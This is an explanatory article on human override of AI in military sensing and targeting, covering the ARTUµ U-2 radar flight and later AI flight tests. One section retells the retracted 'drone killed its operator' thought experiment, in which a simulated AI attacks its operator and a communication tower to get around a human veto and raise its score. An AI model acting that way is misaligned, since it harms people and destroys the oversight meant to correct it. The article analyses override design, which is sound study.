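# Human override of AI control over military sensors and targeting

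## Sensors, targeting and the ways a person can intervene

Armed forces use software, increasingly built on machine learning, to run parts of the process from detecting an object to attacking it. Some of this software steers a radar or camera. Some sorts what the sensors detect and recommends targets, and in a few weapons it also selects the target and fires. Human override is a person's power to cancel or replace a decision that the AI has made or is carrying out. Whether people should keep that power depends a good deal on the decision, because little that is true of an AI pointing a radar is also true of an AI launching a missile.

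### From first detection to attack

US doctrine on joint targeting divides the attack on a target that turns up during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). Suppose the target is a truck carrying a missile launcher, driving along a road where nobody expected it.

The process starts with search, because nobody finds a truck unless a sensor covers the road it is on. At this stage an AI can handle sensor control, which means deciding where a radar, camera or receiver points, for how long and for what purpose. A radar's time is limited, so observing a known object leaves less time to scan for new ones. A person can overrule the AI by turning the sensor elsewhere or by changing the priorities the software uses.

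Software marks an echo, a patch of heat or a radio signal as an object when it stands out enough from the background. The Joint Chiefs call a detection that merits a closer look an "emerging target". Staff may then treat it as a potential target, keep sensors on it for longer, dismiss it, or enter it on the no-strike list. Software can do much of this sorting. A person can reverse a wrong dismissal only if the detection still appears on somebody's screen.

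To identify the truck, staff focus sensors on it and confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The AI can supply both the label and the coordinates. A person can add information from outside the sensor, which might be a radio message that a friendly unit is using the same road. In *Patriot Wars*, a history of the US Patriot air and missile defence system, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes how the radar detects and classifies an object while people supply context. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, Patriot has one setting for identification (automatic or manual) and another for engagement (automatic or semi-automatic), so human control over the label is separate from human control over the shot.

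Tracking means keeping hold of the truck as it moves. The AI can choose which sensor follows it, how often to update its position, and whether the truck that comes out of a tunnel is the one that went in. An operator can reassign the sensor or reject the match. If the track breaks, the Joint Chiefs expect staff to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step too. (Doctrine puts identification ahead of tracking. Air-defence crews often need the track first, because an aircraft's path helps to show what it is: in course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), flight history is one of the things a crew can call up for an unknown aircraft.)

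Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or group. Staff check the proposed target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted targets, estimate the harm to people and property nearby, and choose a weapon. Then someone with the authority approves the attack. An AI can rank the candidates and propose the weapon, and in some systems it makes the selection itself. Overruling the AI at this point is easy because no weapon has been launched and the target only has to be taken off the list.

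Engagement is the use of a weapon against the selected target. The AI can time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The Joint Chiefs want identification checks to continue throughout the engagement, in case something changes the decision. These checks only make sense if someone can still call off the attack. Assessment comes next, and covers whether the weapon hit and what effect it had. A mistake here can lead to a second attack, because a commander may authorise another strike after a confirmed miss. A person can reject the AI's assessment or ask for another look.

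Some attacks leave hardly any gap between these steps. The Joint Chiefs note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence alone, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that such guns and the Patriot missile system date from the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. With weapons this fast, the crew's preparations matter more than any decision they make during an attack.

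### Four powers of intervention

A person can intervene through prior approval, override, abort or shutdown. These powers differ most in what happens if the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt, a jammed radio link or lack of time.

Prior approval means that a system acts only after a person approves the action. Patriot works this way in semi-automatic mode where, as Hawley explains, it will not fire unless an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode the operator has an override instead, and the system fires unless the operator halts it. The radar, missiles and crew can be the same in both modes, but the mode determines whether the system fires if the crew does nothing.

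Human-factors specialists call these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. According to the MIT slides, consent leaves more of the thinking to a Patriot crew but takes longer than exception. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, favours consent except when there is almost no time to act, because operators who must give approval have to stay engaged. Neither arrangement is safe if the crew hesitates, since a system that needs approval to fire will let an enemy missile through, and one that fires unless overridden can destroy an airliner.

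Abort is the power to stop a weapon after its release. Hawley records that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. The Harop, made by the Israeli manufacturer IAI, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area looking for a target and then dives onto it. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) advertises an endurance of nine hours, a "man-in-the-loop attack" and the ability to abort. If the person does nothing after committing such a weapon to an attack, it carries on to the target. Abort also requires a working link to the weapon and a weapon that can respond. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, and its crew can stop it from firing more but cannot recall the rounds already fired at an aircraft.

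Shutdown disables the system, or at least one of its functions. Unless someone shuts it down, the system keeps making every decision its settings allow. Shutdown is blunt, because a ship that switches off its gun to prevent one bad shot also loses its defence against the next missile. Shutdown also can't recall a weapon that is already guiding itself.

Crews can also disable just one part of a system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hawley writes, commanders had Patriot launchers put on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so the system again held fire if the crew did nothing. But once a launcher was ready, the system could fire without further approval from the crew, even if the person who gave the order only meant to prepare.

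### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the definitions that many later writers use. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop can do both without any human input or interaction. "In the loop" therefore corresponds to prior approval, and "on the loop" to override.

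The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target, using definitions from its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the two vocabularies as follows. The examples are the ones that fit best.

| Loop term | US category | Plain definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
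| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected | Harop, with a person controlling the attack |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention | Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars |

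The match is rough, partly because the US categories overlap. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, IHRC (2013), noted that the Pentagon's "autonomous" category includes supervised weapons, so the label doesn't show whether a person can override the weapon.

The semi-autonomous category also allows more autonomy than "in the loop" suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, put the selected ones in order, determine when to fire and home in, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. The category includes fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch, so an operator who has selected a target and fired may have no way to intervene afterwards. Patriot in automatic mode is in a more autonomous category, yet its crew can both override and abort. Whether an operator can override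 a weapon therefore has to be judged from its controls rather than its category.

The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person selects the specific target or target group. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes Harpy as "fully autonomous" and also as "Fire and Forget", a label otherwise applied to semi-autonomous missiles. People launch Harpy against radars as a type of target, but nobody selects the particular radar it attacks. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt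 down the individual tanks as targets that a person selected.

The category also doesn't depend on hardware alone, since a change of procedure could move a drone from one category to the other. The same article covers the Altius drones, which the US company Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop.

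Loop terms also fail to specify how much the person does. Human Rights Watch addresses this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) is vaguer, defining "in the loop" as generally conveying a degree of direct human involvement in a process. By that standard, an analyst who checks an image early on is in the loop even if nobody can stop the missile.

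### Control of a sensor and control of a weapon

All three US categories apply to weapon systems. The Department of Defense's directive does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an AI that steers the radar on an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, as one did on a 2020 U-2 flight with no pilot override. Horowitz and Kahn argue that decision-support software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system either, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. Together, a sensor AI and a recommending AI could find a truck, label it and put it at the top of a target list without either being an autonomous weapon.

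It is reasonable to treat control over sensors differently from control over targeting, because an operator can quickly turn back a radar pointed at the wrong valley but can't undo a missile strike on the wrong truck. The radar error doesn't itself injure anyone, though the lost seconds may matter.

Controlling a sensor and choosing a target are separate decisions, but one machine may make both. IAI advertises Harpy as "sensor & shooter combined in a single platform". Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. Where and when the seeker switches on largely determines what these missiles can hit, so controlling the sensor comes very close to selecting the target. The Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

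Even when the sensor and the weapon are far apart, where the AI points the sensor limits what anyone downstream can judge. Suppose the AI holds a camera tightly on a truck to keep the best possible track, which is reasonable for a high-priority target. The officer who must approve the strike sees a steady picture and a high-confidence label, but not the bus that has stopped just outside the frame. The officer has prior approval in its full form and can refuse anything on the screen, but cannot judge what the sensor was never pointed at. The officer would also miss a second launcher on a road that the AI stopped scanning an hour ago. The display presents a proposed strike for someone to accept or refuse, but gives no sign of unwatched areas unless it also shows where they are and how long they have gone unwatched.

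## The 2020 U-2 flight in which an AI ran the radar with no pilot override

On 15 December 2020 a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft took off from Beale Air Force Base in California on a training flight. After takeoff, a program called ARTUµ (pronounced "Artoo", after the Star Wars robot) took over its radar. ARTUµ decided when the radar should search the ground for missile launchers and when it should search the sky for aircraft that might attack the U-2. The Air Force had deliberately given the pilot no way to override those decisions.

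The date of 15 December comes from *AI Copilot*, the U.S. Air Force's main press release on the flight. Kahn's (2020) Fortune article, *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, gives 14 December, and Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* gives 16 December. The Air Force's date is almost certainly right, because the official behind the project wrote that the flight took place on a Tuesday, and the 15th was a Tuesday.

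### A game-playing algorithm and a five-person laboratory

That official was Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the Air Force at the time. He gave the job to the U-2 Federal Laboratory at Beale. According to Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021), the lab's five members were Major Ray Tierney, a U-2 pilot who founded it in 2019; a National Guardsman who had worked for IBM; and three civilians with doctorates in machine learning, astrophysics and applied mathematics.

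They did the work in one or two months, depending on the account. *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020), a U.S. Air Force release from Beale the day after the flight, dates Roper's challenge to "only two months ago". Defense News, which interviewed both Roper and Tierney, puts it in mid-November, one month before the flight. Roper had set the laboratory an earlier challenge that autumn, to change a U-2's software in flight, so the two-month figure may conflate the two challenges.

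The team started from µZero, usually written MuZero, an algorithm that the London company DeepMind had developed to play games without knowing their rules in advance. MuZero learns from experience how a game responds to its moves, then uses that knowledge to look ahead and pick the move with the best expected result. It reached superhuman play in chess, Go, shogi and many Atari video games. According to Kahn, the Air Force turned radar operation into another game, in which the program scored points for finding enemy targets and lost them if the simulated U-2 was shot down. DeepMind, which had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons, told Fortune that it had no role in the project, had licensed nothing to the Air Force and had learned about ARTUµ from the press.

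The scoring matters for override because it settles in advance a decision that a pilot might otherwise make in the air. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a launcher adds 1 point and losing the aircraft subtracts 10. A program that maximises its expected score will accept up to an extra 10% chance of losing the aircraft to find one more launcher. If a loss subtracts 100 points, it will accept only 1%. On a real mission, whoever picks those numbers is deciding how much danger the pilot should be in, and a pilot without an override can't revise that decision if conditions look worse than they did in simulation.

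The Air Force reports more than half a million simulated "training iterations". Aviation Week attributes a larger figure to Roper, over a million simulated missions in several weeks. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because an iteration may not be the same as a mission.

During the flight, ARTUµ played against a second program, which the Air Force describes only as "another dynamic computer algorithm". In *Dr Will Roper* (2020), the Defense Writers Group's transcript of a press briefing three days later, Roper calls it a "fairly smart system" that was trying to thwart ARTUµ's search for launchers. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, had earlier told Breaking Defense by email that he suspected the second program was a proven algorithm searching for the same targets, as a baseline for comparison. Roper's account deserves more weight because the project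 was his. Either way, as Aviation Week pointed out, ARTUµ did not face a real enemy's countermeasures.

### What ARTUµ controlled

ARTUµ took control of the radar after take-off. The Air Force made it responsible for "sensor employment and tactical navigation", and its main task was to find enemy launchers. The pilot, a major whom the service identified only by the call sign Vudu, flew the aircraft and watched for hostile aircraft. The pilot and ARTUµ used the same radar. Breaking Defense reports that the mission lasted two and a half hours, and Defense News reports that ARTUµ passed the locations of launchers to the pilot.

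The words "no pilot override" come from Roper's Popular Mechanics article and apply to one decision. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) quotes Roper's statement that ARTUµ "made final calls on devoting the radar to missile hunting versus self-protection". The pilot was supposed to coordinate with ARTUµ on the use of the radar, so he could presumably ask for an air search, but ARTUµ made the final decision.

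People set the limits of this authority before the flight. The laboratory ran ARTUµ in a software container, which packages a program with everything it needs and seals it off from the aircraft's other software. Roper compared this to a breaker box with a switch for each subsystem, and for this flight the radar's switch was on. In the same article, quoted in DiMascio's *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman*, Roper explained that operators could "choose what AI won't do to accept the operational risk of what it will". He told reporters that the Air Force could not have put AI on the U-2 without containers, because certifying the software as safe would have been a nightmare.

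The switches also cut ARTUµ off from the U-2's passive receivers, which pick up enemy transmissions and which crews often use to decide where to point the radar. Aviation Week suggested that ARTUµ might have searched less well without them. Kahn writes that ARTUµ had final authority over the radar "and other sensors", but Aviation Week reports that it controlled only the radar, which fits Roper's account better.

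ARTUµ's control over navigation is less clear than its control over the radar. Roper said at the briefing that ARTUµ had complete control of both, and "zero control of anything else", but he also said that the pilot still had control of the airplane. Probably ARTUµ worked out where the U-2 should go and Vudu flew it there. Dragon Lady Today's *Clouds, Codes and AI on "The Perfect Platform"* (2021), a post on a specialist U-2 blog, describes the usual procedure for a change of course, in which a ground station sends new waypoints and the pilot approves them before they enter the navigation system. The post describes it as unclear whether Vudu had to approve ARTUµ's waypoints in the same way. If he did, ARTUµ needed his approval for the route but operated the radar without any human decision.

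The Air Force said ARTUµ did tasks that the pilot would otherwise do. According to Dragon Lady Today, however, the ground station normally controls this radar, and the pilot does little more than enter a few digits from a checklist when a fault code appears. If that is right, ARTUµ mostly replaced people on the ground, and the pilot lost a power that U-2 pilots seldom have. None of the official accounts makes clear whether the ground station could have taken back control of the radar.

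It is also unclear whether anyone could have switched ARTUµ off. The comparison to a breaker box suggests that someone could, so Vudu may have been able to cut off ARTUµ's access to the radar entirely but not to change a particular radar decision. Roper spoke of letting the pilot choose what to hand over, but did not say whether Vudu could take back the radar during this flight.

The flight involved no weapon. The U-2 is a reconnaissance aircraft, and none of the accounts mentions a weapon on board or a launch by anyone else. The official description mentions a "simulated missile strike", but it's not obvious whose missiles these were. Kahn writes that ARTUµ's reconnaissance helped to select targets for the strike, which would make the strike American. But according to the press release, the mission took place "during" the strike and ARTUµ looked for enemy launchers, so the missiles could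 just as well have been the enemy's.

Breaking Defense and Dragon Lady Today both took the launchers to be air defences. Dragon Lady Today imagines ARTUµ spotting a possible missile site, taking a sharper image, comparing it with known patterns and plotting a route around it. If the launchers were air defences, finding them would itself have helped to protect the U-2, and the two uses of the radar would have been less opposed than Roper's sentence implies. None of these accounts describes ARTUµ deciding what to attack. It controlled the sensor and had some part in identifying what the sensor found, but it had no authority to select or engage targets.

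### Radar time as a shared budget

ARTUµ controlled how the radar divided a fixed amount of time between its two jobs. The Air Force published no scan times, so the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that one search of the sky takes 2 seconds, that the radar spends the rest of its time scanning the ground, and that an enemy fighter is closing at 500 metres per second.

| Start of one air search to the next | Radar time spent on the sky | Radar time left for the ground | Distance the fighter closes in that interval |
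|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 80% | 5 km |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 90% | 10 km |
| 40 seconds | 5% | 95% | 20 km |

Searching for the fighter every 40 seconds instead of every 10 raises the share of radar time spent looking for launchers from 80% to 95%, but it lets the fighter fly four times as far between searches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far away the radar can detect the fighter. A 20 km delay in detection removes a tenth of the warning distance if the radar can detect the fighter at 200 km, but half if it can detect it only at 40 km.

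The right split can therefore change within a minute, and the pilot may know about the change before the software can detect it. For example, ARTUµ might be searching the sky every 40 seconds when a radio call warns the pilot that two fighters have taken off nearby. ARTUµ has no access to the radio and its last search found no aircraft, so nothing would prompt it to search more often. A pilot with an override would switch to a search every 10 seconds, giving up 15 percentage points of ground coverage until the danger passed, but a pilot without one would still have to wait 40 seconds between searches.

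The pilot can still respond by turning the U-2 away or using its jammers, since ARTUµ controls only the radar and perhaps the route. But turning away may mean abandoning the mission over a problem that a few seconds of radar time might have solved. The pilot also cannot correct ARTUµ when it is wrong about the ground, for instance when it keeps returning to a decoy.

An override can also waste radar time. A nervous pilot who insisted on a search every 10 seconds for an hour, when one every 40 seconds would have been enough, would take nine minutes away from the hunt for launchers. If ARTUµ was better than pilots at dividing the radar's time, some overrides would have made the result worse.

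The stakes would probably be lower on a real U-2 than in the example. Dragon Lady Today points out that the aircraft's electronic warfare system, which warns of threats and jams them, has a longer range than this radar, and that flying above 70,000 feet keeps the U-2 away from many interceptors. It is also uncertain how the radar searched the sky. The radar is built to image the ground to the side of the aircraft, and The War Zone noted that U-2s don't usually carry a traditional air-search radar. Dragon Lady Today suggests that engineers may have fitted an air search into the gaps between the pulses of the ground search. If so, the two searches would compete much less for radar time, and ARTUµ's "final calls" would have mattered less than Roper's account suggests.

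### Mission commander or radar operator

In the Air Force's main release, Roper said that AI had been put "safely in command" of an American military system for the first time. The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time* quotes him as calling ARTUµ "the mission commander, the final decision authority on the human-machine team" in Popular Mechanics. The wing at Beale listed ARTUµ as a pilot on the flight manifest. Roper approved, on the grounds that nobody expects a pilot to be infallible.

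"Mission commander" overstates ARTUµ's role. A mission commander can change the plan or call off the mission, and nothing in the public accounts indicates that ARTUµ could do either. Vudu told the Washington Post, in remarks repeated by The War Zone, that the AI's role was "very narrow" and that he was "still very much the pilot in command". Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI to Operate the Radar on a U-2 Spy Plane* (2020) described ARTUµ as essentially a radar operator, which is much more accurate. However, a human radar operator would run an air search when the pilot ordered one, whereas the pilot could not override ARTUµ's control of the radar.

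Roper's claim that the flight was a first is also too broad. *Air Force U-2 Surveillance Plane Flies First Mission with AI Copilot* (2020), a Military.com article, pointed out that F-16 fighters already carried an automatic system to keep them from flying into the ground. On the ground and at sea, Patriot and Phalanx could already fire without human approval. Engineers wrote the rules for those systems, whereas ARTUµ learned to use the radar by playing a game. The flight may well have been the first time the US military put a program that had learned its task in charge of equipment in the air.

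The breaker box protected the aircraft by keeping faults in ARTUµ from reaching the flight controls. Roper argued that this turns a safety risk into a mission risk, which military crews know how to judge. His argument works for a test with simulated danger, but it is weaker in combat if the pilot also relies on the radar to spot threats. ARTUµ could then get the U-2 shot down by dividing the radar badly between tasks, even without access to the flight controls. The laboratory assumed that this could happen, since its own scoring deducted points for lost aircraft.

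In a passage that Kahn quotes, Roper wrote that the decision to give ARTUµ the final say was "less about any particular mission than how completely our military must embrace AI". An Air Force spokesman, Josh Benedetti, told the Washington Post that the designers had omitted a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Neither of them argued that an override would have made ARTUµ slower or worse at finding launchers. Roper did tell reporters that ARTUµ did its job faster than people can, but a program can be faster than a pilot and still let the pilot correct it. The flight offers no evidence that the mission went better without an override.

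Roper also did not expect crews to use such software this way. At the briefing he called AI "too fragile today for us to hand the reins completely to it", because an adversary could interfere with it. *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready* (Hitchens, 2020) reported his prediction that pilots would develop an instinct for when to give their AI copilot more control and when to "pull the reins back". Roper said that designers had to give pilots a knob for this. Vudu had no such knob for deciding who got the radar. Roper's views seem to have changed little four years later in CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a public interview. He still expected AI to be "very dupable" and thought that this justified keeping a human in the loop for the time being.

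Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Fortune that he saw "a lot of red flags" in the flight. He argued that the reconnaissance had helped to pick targets and that letting software direct lethal action was only a small step further. He found Benedetti's explanation disingenuous and took it as a sign that the US military was moving towards aircraft that would fly, select targets and fire by themselves.

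This overstates what happened on the flight. ARTUµ had no weapon and selected nothing for attack, and the claim about picking targets rests on an uncertain reading of one phrase in a press release. It is more plausible as a worry about what might come next. The breaker box makes it easy to widen a program's authority, and Roper's own example of a next step was to let the AI handle the stick and rudder while flying through a dense field of enemy radars. He also told reporters that ARTUµ or something like it would fly Skyborg, a planned drone cheap enough for the Air Force to lose, and that the technology was ready for many missions. But he was talking about flying the drone and did not propose letting the software decide when to fire. A program trained to point a radar would also need new training before it could choose targets, and someone would have to decide to connect it to a weapon.

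Sharkey also criticised the Air Force's talk of moving at "machine speed", which he said makes human oversight meaningless. Speed is a serious problem for overseeing a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but less obviously for overseeing the U-2's radar. If the choice over the radar resembled the one in the example above, a pilot would have had time to make it.

Some people who welcomed the flight also had questions about control. Hawk Carlisle, a retired general who had run Air Combat Command, called it "fantastic" in an interview with Breaking Defense, but said the real question was where a person in the loop needs to be. Gunzinger was also enthusiastic, but complained that the announcement had too little detail to tell what the AI's limits had been.

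### What the Air Force did not disclose

The results are as vague as the boundaries. Roper said that ARTUµ "did very well", Vudu said that it performed well at the tasks it faced, and the press release records that pilot and AI achieved the mission's objectives. None of these statements comes with a number, and one flight could not have shown how reliable ARTUµ was in any case. The public accounts also leave out:

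- how many launchers ARTUµ found, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm
- whether there were physical launchers for the radar to detect, or only simulated ones
- how ARTUµ actually divided the radar's time, and how its training weighed a lost aircraft against a launcher found
- whether the pilot had to approve changes of course
- whether the pilot or the ground station could have shut ARTUµ out of the radar
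- how a pilot with an override, or an ordinary ground crew, would have done in the same scenario
- whether the pilot ever wanted the radar for one purpose while ARTUµ was using it for the other

The most important question for judging the missing override is whether Vudu and ARTUµ disagreed about the radar during those two and a half hours. If they never did, an override would have made no difference on that flight. If they did, the Air Force has a record of at least one case in which a pilot wanted to overrule the software and could not, and it could check which of them was right.

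Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had "a really good chance" of entering operations by the summer of 2021, after potentially millions more virtual missions and once the Air Force had worked out how to certify it. He also considered letting hackers attack it at the DEF CON security conference to find out how an enemy might fool it. Roper left the Air Force on 20 January 2021, and it is unclear whether ARTUµ ever flew a real mission.

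## Later tests and what a trial without intervention can show

The U-2 flight was unusual because the Air Force deliberately left the pilot without an override. In the main flight tests since then, a person has either sat in the cockpit, able to take over from the AI, or given the order to fire. The organisers have often reported that nobody had to step in. Readers can easily mistake such a report for evidence that the person was unnecessary.

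### AI dogfights in the X-62A

The best-known of these tests used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that software can fly it. The school and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The school's commandant described the December flights as the first in which machine-learning agents controlled a fighter's flight path (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to DARPA (2023), those flights had no major issues, but the results differed somewhat from the simulations.

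The AI first faced a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI but never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) adds that the two pilots switched between different AI agents to test their performance. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won.

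The Air Force concluded that the flights had proved that "non-deterministic" AI, which may respond differently to the same situation, can be safe in aviation. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called this "a transformational moment" and flew in the aircraft in May 2024. According to FlightGlobal, neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, made the narrower claim that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing of autonomous AI in the air could start. The testers had chosen the AI's only opponent, so the dogfights show little about how well an AI would select targets.

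### Four questions about an unused switch

Reports that no human had to take over from the AI tend to conflate four questions: whether an override existed, whether anyone used it, whether it would have worked, and whether it was needed.

The X-62A had an override, but it is not entirely clear whether anyone used it. Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, which were part of the 21 flights, while Defense News reports more broadly that the pilots never had to take over flying. The pilots did intervene in another way, by repeatedly changing which AI agent was flying.

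A flight on which nobody pressed the switch can't show whether it would have worked. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who saw the AI turn into the other aircraft at that distance would have had roughly a second to notice, decide, disconnect the AI and steer away, so even a working switch might have been too late.

There are at least three possible explanations for why the pilots did not use the override. The AI may have flown without a serious error, it may have made errors that the pilots missed, or it may have made errors that they saw but tolerated because there was enough room to recover. The override was clearly unnecessary only in the first case, and only on those flights.

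### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023, a widely reported story seemed to answer all four questions. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. As PolitiFact recounts the story, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the AI responded to a human "no-go" by attacking the operator. After trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

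The simulation, which appeared to show a badly needed override failing when someone used it, never took place. On 2 June the society added a note to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see the danger.

The story spread widely before the correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces it from the society's write-up of the conference to a screenshot on social media. The defence site TWZ (formerly The War Zone) covered it as *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* and later added the correction. People probably believed the story because the speaker's job made it credible and because the detail of the tower sounds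 like something an engineer would have had to observe. Nobody sharing the screenshot had a test report that gave the number of runs, described the simulator or recorded what the operator did.

The thought experiment makes the reasonable point that a program can raise its score by blocking a veto if it scores points for destroying missile sites and loses none for defying the veto. But destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire unless someone forbids it. If the drone needed a "yes" for each attack, and software outside the AI's reach enforced that rule, it could not fire at all after cutting its own link. In the version that most people read, a human gave the final instruction, which sounds like prior approval, yet the AI gained by silencing the human, which makes sense only for an override. An actual test would have required someone to decide whether the drone needed approval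 or could fire unless overridden.

### Firing cues in the Gripen E

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI from the European defence company Helsing, fly its Gripen E fighter in combat beyond visual range. In such combat, pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can detect only with sensors. The three test flights took place over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. On the third, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D.

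The pilot had a different kind of control over Centaur's flying than over firing. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if needed, so the pilot could override the flying. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", which amounts to prior approval, although the missile was simulated.

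Defence Industry Europe writes instead that Centaur "issued fire commands" against the other Gripen. Taken literally, that would mean the AI decided to shoot and carried out the engagement. Saab's wording is more likely to be right, and TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* also describes firing cues to the pilot.

The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and Saab reports that they also disabled command-and-control data, which a fighter receives from outside. The three flights are therefore more informative than three repeats of one set-up. The most useful figures for judging the human's part would be how many cues the pilot refused and how many of those refusals were correct. Saab has since moved on to its own AI agent, and *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that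 this agent has flown a Gripen E in similar scenarios.

### AI and fighter sensors in 2026

In 2026, two American programmes came closer to the kind of control that ARTUµ had over the U-2's radar. In April the Test Pilot School fitted the X-62A with a Lockheed Martin pod that detects aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used the pod's live infrared data to steer the X-62A through 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights.

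In this test the sensor's data guided the aircraft, which is different from an AI deciding where the sensor should look. An Air Force officer at the school called the test an expansion "towards" AI control of multiple sensors and air vehicles. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A will get a new radar only in the next phase of its upgrade. A parallel set of flights tested safety rules that keep the software within limits set by its users. Rules like these make it harder to interpret a safety pilot's inaction, since an automatic limit may have caught the error before the pilot needed to act.

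The other programme, VENOM, converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of them in Florida and that engineers had automated the jet's "flight controls and sensors". The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. DARPA describes the AI as controlling flight and does not specify which sensors are automated, so it is unclear whether the AI decided how to use the radar on these flights. If the switch transfers control of both the flying and the sensors, a pilot who disagreed only with how the AI was using the radar would also have to take over the flying during combat.

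Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who had moved from the Test Pilot School to DARPA, said in July that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat. How radar time is divided matters a great deal beyond visual range, because a pilot cannot look out of the window for what the radar has missed.

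### Missiles from uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target was digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

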